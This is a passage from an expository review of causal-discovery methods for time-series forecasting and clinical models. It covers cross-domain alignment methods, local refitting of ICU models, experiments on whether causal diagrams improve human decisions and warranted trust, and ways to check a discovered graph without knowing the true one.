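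A follow-up, *Time-Series Domain Adaptation via Sparse Associative Structure Alignment* (2022), found that the original method made the link strengths of different domains almost identical. This discards real differences, such as the same pump having a stronger effect in one plant than in another. The revised method therefore adds information specific to each domain.

### From associations to Granger causality

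Granger causality alignment (GCA), from *Transferable Time-Series Forecasting under Causal Conditional Shift* (2021), comes closer to causal discovery. It infers a table of lagged Granger links for each site and uses the links to forecast. A penalty on the average absolute difference between the two tables pulls the new site's table towards the old site's. The old table stays fixed during this step, so scarce data from the new site can't distort it. Unlike SASA, GCA trains on labelled data from the new site, and the experiments used 5% of that data.

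On air pollution, GCA had an average error of 0.181, compared with 0.207 for SASA and 0.213 for an LSTM trained on the same data. Autoformer, a general forecasting network adapted to the new city, came much closer, averaging 0.187 and doing better than GCA on three of the 12 city pairs. GCA's lead was much larger on recordings of human motion, where its error was 0.122, compared with 0.201 for the LSTM and 0.318 for Autoformer.

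Without the penalty that aligns the two tables, GCA did only slightly worse, so much of its advantage seems to come from forecasting with a sparse set of lagged links, as in the anomaly detector that used PCMCI's links. The paper also reports that forecasts on simulated data were best when the inferred graph was exactly right, but this comparison comes from a single training run, during which the forecasts and the graph would both tend to improve whether or not the graph helped the forecasts.

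Latent Causality Alignment (LCA) extends the idea to data with very many variables. *Time Series Domain Adaptation via Latent Invariant Causal Mechanism* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two videos, one of a walking person and one of a walking monster. The pixels don't act on each other, but the joints of a skeleton move in the same way in both videos. LCA infers a small number of hidden variables like these joints, finds the Granger links between them, and aligns those links across domains.

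For forecasting, the researchers included strong recent networks in the comparison. They combined each with gradient reversal, a standard technique that trains a network to ignore features that reveal which domain the data came from. The average squared errors over the 12 transfers in each of two data sets were:

| Method | What it aligns | Wearable sensors | Human motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCA | Granger links | 0.81 | 0.217 |
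| SASA | Associations | 0.77 | 0.181 |
| TimeMixer with gradient reversal | General features | 0.64 | 0.085 |
| LCA | Links between hidden variables | 0.61 | 0.069 |

TimeMixer, which models neither causal nor associative links between domains, beat both older alignment methods by a wide margin. GCA also did worse than SASA, though it had beaten SASA in its own tests. GCA had no labelled data from the new domain this time, so these results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they give no reason to prefer Granger links to plain associations.

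LCA did best, with an error about 4% lower than TimeMixer's on the wearable sensors and 18% lower on human motion. The researchers tested LCA without its causal alignment step only on video, so we don't know how much of the improvement on sensor data comes from that step. LCA's links are also hard to interpret because they connect unnamed hidden variables, which an engineer can't compare with a piping plan.

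Two independent benchmarks give further reason for caution about small leads. *ADATIME* (2022) found that adaptation methods developed for images, once carefully tuned, were competitive with those designed for time series. It also found that researchers often used labels from the new domain to select the final model, although the methods are meant for sites without labels. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations* (2026) studied four methods that adapt a model without access to the original training data, and found that the choice of underlying network affected performance more than the choice of adaptation method. Neither result is specific to causal alignment, but when an alignment method comes with a new network, that network also needs to be tested without the alignment.

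### More data or local refitting

A hospital with some patient records of its own can also refit an imported model. For their linear models, Londschien and colleagues minimised

Σ (y − Xβ)² + α × ‖β − β_imported‖²

over the local patients. The second term is the squared distance from the imported coefficients. A large α keeps the model close to them, and a small one lets the local data decide.

With very few local patients, the hospital's best strategy was to use the imported model unchanged. With more, it was to refit that model, and beyond a certain number it was to ignore the external data and train its own. For five of the main databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once the hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000. For creatinine and lactate on the children's database, they were only as useful as data from about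 100 local patients.

External data can also replace a causal method. Londschien and colleagues report that a large foundation model by Burger and colleagues, trained on many intensive care records without any anchor penalty, also performed as well as a model trained on several thousand local patients. In that work, quadrupling the external data helped about as much as doubling the local data. If the same held for the anchor models, a penalty that doubled the number of local patients needed to match them would help as much as quadrupling the external data. Adding the penalty would be much easier than collecting that data, because training an anchor boosting model on a million observations takes about a minute on a large computer, but only some databases showed a gain of that size.

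*Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) also trains a model on several pooled databases, and reports effective transfer to a data set outside that pool. The model is open source, so other researchers could use it to test whether an invariance penalty still helps after training on pooled data.

Local refitting can bring far larger gains than 1 to 3%. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) applied networks trained in Boston to three other databases. Without retraining, the mortality model had an AUROC of 0.87 on data from Bern, 0.83 on eICU and 0.49 on data from Amsterdam, which is no better than guessing. After retraining on local data, its AUROC was at least 0.955 on all three.

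These mortality scores are high partly because the model uses data from the last 48 hours of each stay, when death is often close, so they don't show that it could give an early warning. Pardo and colleagues also rescaled the inputs for each database when they retrained the model, but not when they used it unchanged, so some of the gain from retraining may come from the rescaling. Even so, the failure in Amsterdam is far larger than any improvement from anchor regression.

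The same study tried to predict whether a patient would leave intensive care within 48 hours. The Boston model scored only 0.55 to 0.65 elsewhere, and networks trained from scratch on local data did at least as well as retrained ones. Pardo and colleagues think that discharge depends more on how a hospital organises its work than on the patient's physiology. If so, the process that determines discharge differs between hospitals, and restricting the model to causes would not make it transfer.

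Simpler models may also transfer better than complex ones, even without causal analysis. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared how well models transferred between a European university hospital and the Boston hospital. Logistic regression and additive models, like the one that revealed the asthma effect, transferred more reliably than boosted trees and neural networks, which often fitted local patterns too closely. As with the anomaly detectors, a fair test therefore has to compare a causal model with an equally simple one built without causal selection.

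Such comparisons are rare in medicine. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) screened 1,761 articles and found only 18 on ways to develop clinical models that transfer well. It says causal methods are rarely used in practice and calls for comparing methods on both simulated and real data.

These accuracy scores don't account for the effort of refitting a model. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes a model used at three Dutch hospitals, each of which has a version based on its own patients. Further local training can improve the model's predictions, but setting it up at each hospital takes time and money, and a small hospital may not have enough records. An invariance penalty is most useful to such a hospital, provided its patients are similar enough to those at the hospitals that supplied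 the data.

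## Does causal structure give people good reason to trust a model?

An accurate model that transfers well is still of little use if its users follow its mistakes or ignore its good advice. Trust in a model is deserved when acting on its output leads to better decisions. An explanation can increase the trust people report, usually on a questionnaire, without making that trust more deserved. Suppose 70% of a monitor's alerts are right, and a doctor accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The doctor then handles 74% of alerts correctly. If a neat diagram persuades the doctor to accept 95% of the right alerts and 80% of the wrong ones, the doctor trusts the monitor more but handles only 72.5% of alerts correctly.

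### Correct diagrams, worse decisions

Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, ran four online experiments with American adults. In the first, 1,718 people advised a new student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. The best of the four options was a healthy diet, which 88.8% of people chose without extra information, compared with 82.7% of those who also read a text about the causes of weight gain and 80.1% of those who saw the same causes in a diagram. The diagram followed standard health guidance, so errors in it can't explain the drop. People who called the diagram helpful were no more accurate than those who did not.

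The second experiment asked about managing type 2 diabetes. Among people without the disease, a diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6%. Among people who had it, the share fell from 61.5% to 50%, but there were only 23 of them, so this could be chance. A third experiment repeated both questions with new participants and also asked how confident they were:

| Question | Information | Correct | Very confident |
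|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | None | 89.1% | 82.6% |
| Weight | Causal diagram | 77.4% | 69.5% |
| Diabetes, people without it | None | 66.9% | 41.7% |
| Diabetes, people without it | Causal diagram | 86.6% | 68.8% |

Confidence rose and fell with accuracy, as appropriate trust requires. But every diagram was correct, so we can't tell from this experiment whether novices would have become just as confident with a wrong one.

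Zheng and colleagues suspect that people struggle to combine a diagram with what they already believe. Participants in the fourth experiment could use causal information when the diagrams or texts described invented systems, such as robots that respond to coloured lights, and they answered about 80% of those questions correctly. But on a question about retirement savings, causal information lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 58.0%. This drop did not depend on whether people had investment experience or thought they knew a lot, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the explanation.

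In a follow-up study, *Causal information changes how we reason* (Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues, 2025), 337 people answered four questions about health and finance and explained each answer. They were right 61.6% of the time with no information, 53.5% with a causal text and 50.1% with a diagram. Many considered factors the diagram did not cover, such as side effects or how hard a diet is to keep. People whose beliefs partly matched the information did worse with a text, and those who said they had relied on the diagram alone did better with a diagram.

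Engineers and clinicians also have firm beliefs about their plants and patients, so the same difficulty could arise. But they know far more than these participants did, so the effect may differ in size.

### Showing only the relevant arrows

The size of the diagram matters too. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, compared full causal diagrams with versions cut down to the paths that bear on the decision. The shares of people who chose the target answer were:

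| Experiment | No diagram | Relevant paths only | Relevant paths plus two variables | Full diagram | Full diagram, relevant paths highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 68% | 84% | – | 68% | – |
| Twelve everyday topics | 59% | 73% | – | 60% | – |
| Twelve topics, highlighting | 66% | – | – | 65% | 81% |
| Twelve topics, small additions | 54% | 75% | 63% | 59% | – |

People did no better with a full diagram than with none, and adding two variables to a small diagram removed most of its benefit. Highlighting restored that benefit, which suggests that people mainly have trouble finding the relevant part of the diagram.

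This is a problem for causal discovery, which usually aims to recover every link. PCMCI kept 533 links for the SWaT water plant, and few operators could use such a graph in an emergency. Software could display only the paths around an alarm, but it would have to work out which paths are relevant, and it might hide one that leads to a side effect. Kleinberg and Marsh didn't have this difficulty because they knew the target answer before they cut the diagrams, so their small versions nearly revealed it.

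Readers need more than arrows even when the path is short. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 people as they worked through causal graphs of crops, schooling and supply chains. All 24 used the graph, its values or its colours to orient themselves. But 20 also turned to a plain text to check details such as whether an effect was positive or negative, and 17 raised difficulties such as competing paths or the need to hold other variables fixed. A summary graph without signs or strengths would resolve neither issue.

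Deng and colleagues also ran a survey experiment in which 240 people saw the same correct graphs. Half read a direct explanation and half read a story. The story group scored slightly higher (91.5% against 87.9%), though the main analysis could not rule out chance. That group also reported slightly less trust in the model. Since everyone saw a graph, the experiment does not show whether graphs help.

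### Clinicians, operators and discovered graphs

Research on clinicians mostly concerns AI advice and explanations in general, not causal graphs. It finds that clinicians' trust in AI increases more often than their use of it improves. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found higher reported trust, confidence or willingness to adopt a system in 28 of 57 studies, but a positive change in clinicians' behaviour in only 11. Some of those 11 counted fewer overrides of the AI as a good result, which is true only when its advice is right.

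Explanations can improve diagnosis. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of the 34 studies that measured effects on decisions. In one of them, explanations based on similar examples raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. However, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and that their decisions became much worse when the AI was wrong. Explanations often raised trust in good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

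People can trust a model that has no causal structure. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried a model that matches patients to one of four treatments. The display listed which of the patient's answers counted for and against each prediction, and the psychologists trusted the model partly because this resembled their own reasoning. Kelly and colleagues call this intrinsic trust, as opposed to extrinsic trust, which rests on tests of the model's performance. A causal graph mainly encourages intrinsic trust, but it can look right to an expert and still be wrong. The psychologists in the study also asked for continuing evaluation data.

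The closest test of a discovered graph is in *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), which recorded a program playing a strategy game and tracked how many units of each type both sides had. For every pair of counts, it estimated how one affects the next change in the other with the remaining counts held fixed, and kept the links whose estimated effects were clearly above or below zero. Eight experienced players then predicted what would happen next in the game. They were right in eight of eight cases with the causal graph and in four of eight with feature attributions.

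With only sixteen answers, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, even if the answers were all independent. Only the players without the graph could look back at earlier moments of the game, so the graph was not the only difference between the conditions. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. The players rated their trust above 4 out of 5, but nobody tested whether they would notice a wrong arrow in the graph.

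None of these studies gave clinicians or plant operators a graph discovered from sensor or patient time series and measured their decisions. In *Learning debiased graph representations from the OMOP common data model*, Schulz, Carus and colleagues (2024) applied DYNOTEARS and other methods to the histories of lung cancer patients in a German registry. Medical experts then rated one causal and one statistical graph without knowing which was which. They judged whether the graph was interpretable, whether its order in time was consistent and whether some of its links made causal sense. These ratings measure how plausible a graph is, but they don't show whether doctors treat patients better with it.

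### How a causal graph can mislead

The graph may be wrong. On small groups of river stations, about half of the discovered arrows were not direct links. An operator who sees only the finished diagram cannot tell which arrows are wrong, and novices in particular may accept it without question.

A correct graph can also mislead if the forecaster doesn't use it. Suppose a screen shows the true graph of the pump with two pipes, in which pump X drives sensors Y and Z, but the forecaster computes Z as 0.64 × Y. If sensor Y sticks at 3, the forecast for Z will stay at 1.92 whatever the pump does. An operator who trusts the graph will look for a fault in the pump or the second pipe, because the graph has no arrow from Y to Z.

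Developers can test for this by changing one input at a time and checking that the forecast responds only to the inputs with arrows. Zhang and colleagues instead tested how faithfully their graphs explained the program, by predicting its actions from the causes that the graph gave for them. In a simplified version of the strategy game, the predictions were right 86.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree without a causal graph. The graph therefore described the program fairly well, although the test left out situations in which the graph gave no cause for the action.

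Clinical studies sometimes separate the graph from the predictor on purpose. In *A causal learning framework for the analysis and interpretation*, Ferrari, Gargani and colleagues (2022) searched for a causal graph in the COVID-19 records of 265 patients in Pisa and used it to choose inputs for a decision tree that predicts who will die. With three inputs, the tree was right for 85% of patients, compared with 73% for predicting that everyone survives. A doctor can read this tree directly, so the separation does little harm. But the graph explains only how the researchers chose the inputs, and doesn't show how the tree combines them.

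The third danger is that seeing arrows can lead people to act on them. Kleinberg and Marsh asked about a chain in which food advertisements affect diet and diet affects weight. Without a diagram, 96% of people recommended changing the diet and 1% recommended skipping the advertisements. With a diagram of just that chain, the shares were 55% and 44%.

If the first arrow in such a chain is false, people who act on it will not get the result they want, and sometimes the action itself does damage. Suppose an operator believes a false arrow from Y to Z with an effect of 0.64. To raise Z by 1, the operator will force Y up by about 1.6. Z will not change, and the first pipe will now carry the wrong flow. In a hospital, the misleading link between vasopressors and low blood pressure could lead someone to withhold the drug. A correlation-based model contains the same errors, but its users have less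 reason to read it as advice about what to change.

### Can experts correct the graph?

Defenders of causal graphs can reasonably reply that experts can correct a graph. An engineer who knows that no pipe connects two sensors can delete the arrow between them, but nobody can correct one of a million network weights this way. Doctors could likewise remove the asthma rule because they could read it, although that model wasn't causal.

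Ferrari and colleagues built this kind of correction into their search. Clinicians listed links that doctors agree do not exist, and the algorithm had to exclude them. The researchers also ran the search without the list for comparison. They did not trust the algorithm's arrow directions and left those to the clinicians, so the directions in the final graph come from medical opinion rather than from the data.

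Experts can also correct a graph indirectly, by judging its conclusions. *EvoCause* (2026) describes a graph of alarm types where an arrow means that one alarm triggers another. For each incident, the method keeps only the alarms that went off and identifies those with no incoming arrow as root causes. It then uses experts' labels of the real root causes to guide changes to the graph.

Such labels can't determine every arrow in a causal graph. Suppose alarms A, B and C go off together and the expert names A as the root cause. A chain from A to B to C fits this label, and so does a graph in which A triggers B and C separately. An incident with only B and C could distinguish the two graphs, because the root cause would be B in the chain but both B and C in the other graph. Until such an incident occurs, both graphs give the correct root cause, but only the chain implies that suppressing B would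 prevent C.

Corrections can also be wrong. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, people with diabetes rated their own knowledge of the disease higher than people without it rated theirs, yet scored slightly lower on a test. Trained engineers should do much better, but if they forbid a true arrow, this can create a false one elsewhere in the graph. The evidence so far shows that experts can edit causal graphs, but not how often their edits make a discovered time-series graph more accurate. Researchers could measure this by asking engineers to correct graphs of a plant whose true structure only the researchers know.

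### Checking a graph when nobody knows the true one

Four checks can find errors without a ground-truth graph:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on resampled data | Links that depend on noise or a few unusual cases | A hidden common cause, which affects every sample |
| Compare graphs from different subsets of variables | Contradictions due to failed assumptions or too little data | Errors that are the same in every subset |
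| Ask experts | Impossible arrows and missing links that everyone knows about | False arrows that sound plausible |
| Change the supposed cause | False arrows, including those due to hidden common causes | Effects that are slow, hidden by a controller or outside the tested range |

Resampling is the easiest check. Abdollahi and colleagues used it on COVID-19 records, and links due to the severity of illness survived. With a time series, the analyst should draw blocks of consecutive readings, because drawing single time steps would destroy the lags. When the record omits the pump, the false link from Y to Z is strong enough to appear in almost every sample.

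A related check is to run several algorithms on the same data. *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus* applied 20 of them to 1,808 records with 62 variables and kept the arrows that at least four had found, so an arrow could enter the final graph even if 16 had not found it. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, as the rivers showed. Repeating the search in several hospitals has the same limit. In *Federated causal discovery in medicine*, Rocchi, Scutari and colleagues (2026) warn that unrecorded common causes, patient selection and measurement errors can still produce false links.

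Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, proposed the check on subsets of variables. They argue that a causal method should give compatible answers when applied to different variables from the same system, just as a predictive model should give similar answers on different samples. They prove that incompatible graphs can expose wrong causal conclusions. If a search with X, Y and Z finds no effect of Y on Z, but a search with Y and Z alone finds a definite one, at least one of the graphs is wrong. A method that allows for hidden causes could avoid the contradiction by leaving the link between Y and Z undecided in the second search.

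Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the hidden pump also feeds a third pipe, whose sensor V responds after three steps with the same strength as the others. PCMCI would then draw arrows from Y to Z, from Y to V and from Z to V. Z and V would still have a partial correlation of 0.39 after conditioning on Y, because each sensor is a separate noisy reading of the pump. A search on any two of the sensors would find the same arrow between them as the search on all three, so the graphs would agree perfectly even though all three arrows are false.

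Expert reviewers could catch this mistake if one of them knows that the pipes are separate, but they will not question an arrow that matches a common misconception.

The most direct way to test a causal link is a small intervention. In the pump example, an engineer could force Y one unit higher in 50 randomly chosen steps and leave it at its usual level in 50 others. One step after the forced readings, Z should average 0.64 higher if the pipes are connected, and no higher if a hidden pump drives both sensors. The standard error of this difference is at most 0.2, so 100 steps would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart, which passive recording could not do however long it ran.

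This test checks only one arrow, over a small range, and a controller elsewhere in the plant may cancel the effect before anyone sees it. An engineer can't test every arrow but can test the ones an operator is likely to act on. In hospitals, the equivalent test is usually a clinical trial.

### Use in practice and what the law requires

None of the studies discussed here documents a model built on causal discovery in routine use at a plant or hospital. *LMT* (2026) comes close to a factory setting, building a graph from the written alarm records of machines that handle devices during testing. The graph places alarms at the test site upstream of alarms in the modules that move devices in and out, which makes sense because a stuck device stops the machine and someone then has to clear it. Engineers could use the graph to decide which alarm to investigate first. But the true graph is unknown,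 and the case study aims to produce links that engineers can inspect and discuss, not to measure whether the graph speeds up repairs.

Two laws address whether people can understand and check a model's output, but neither requires causal graphs. The European Union's AI Act requires that users of high-risk systems, which include safety components in water and electricity supply, be able to interpret the output, override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act exempts some clinical decision software from medical device rules if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

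A causal graph could help a developer meet either requirement, but only if the model uses it to make forecasts. A clinician could still review a graph that the model doesn't use, but the recommendation would not be based on it.
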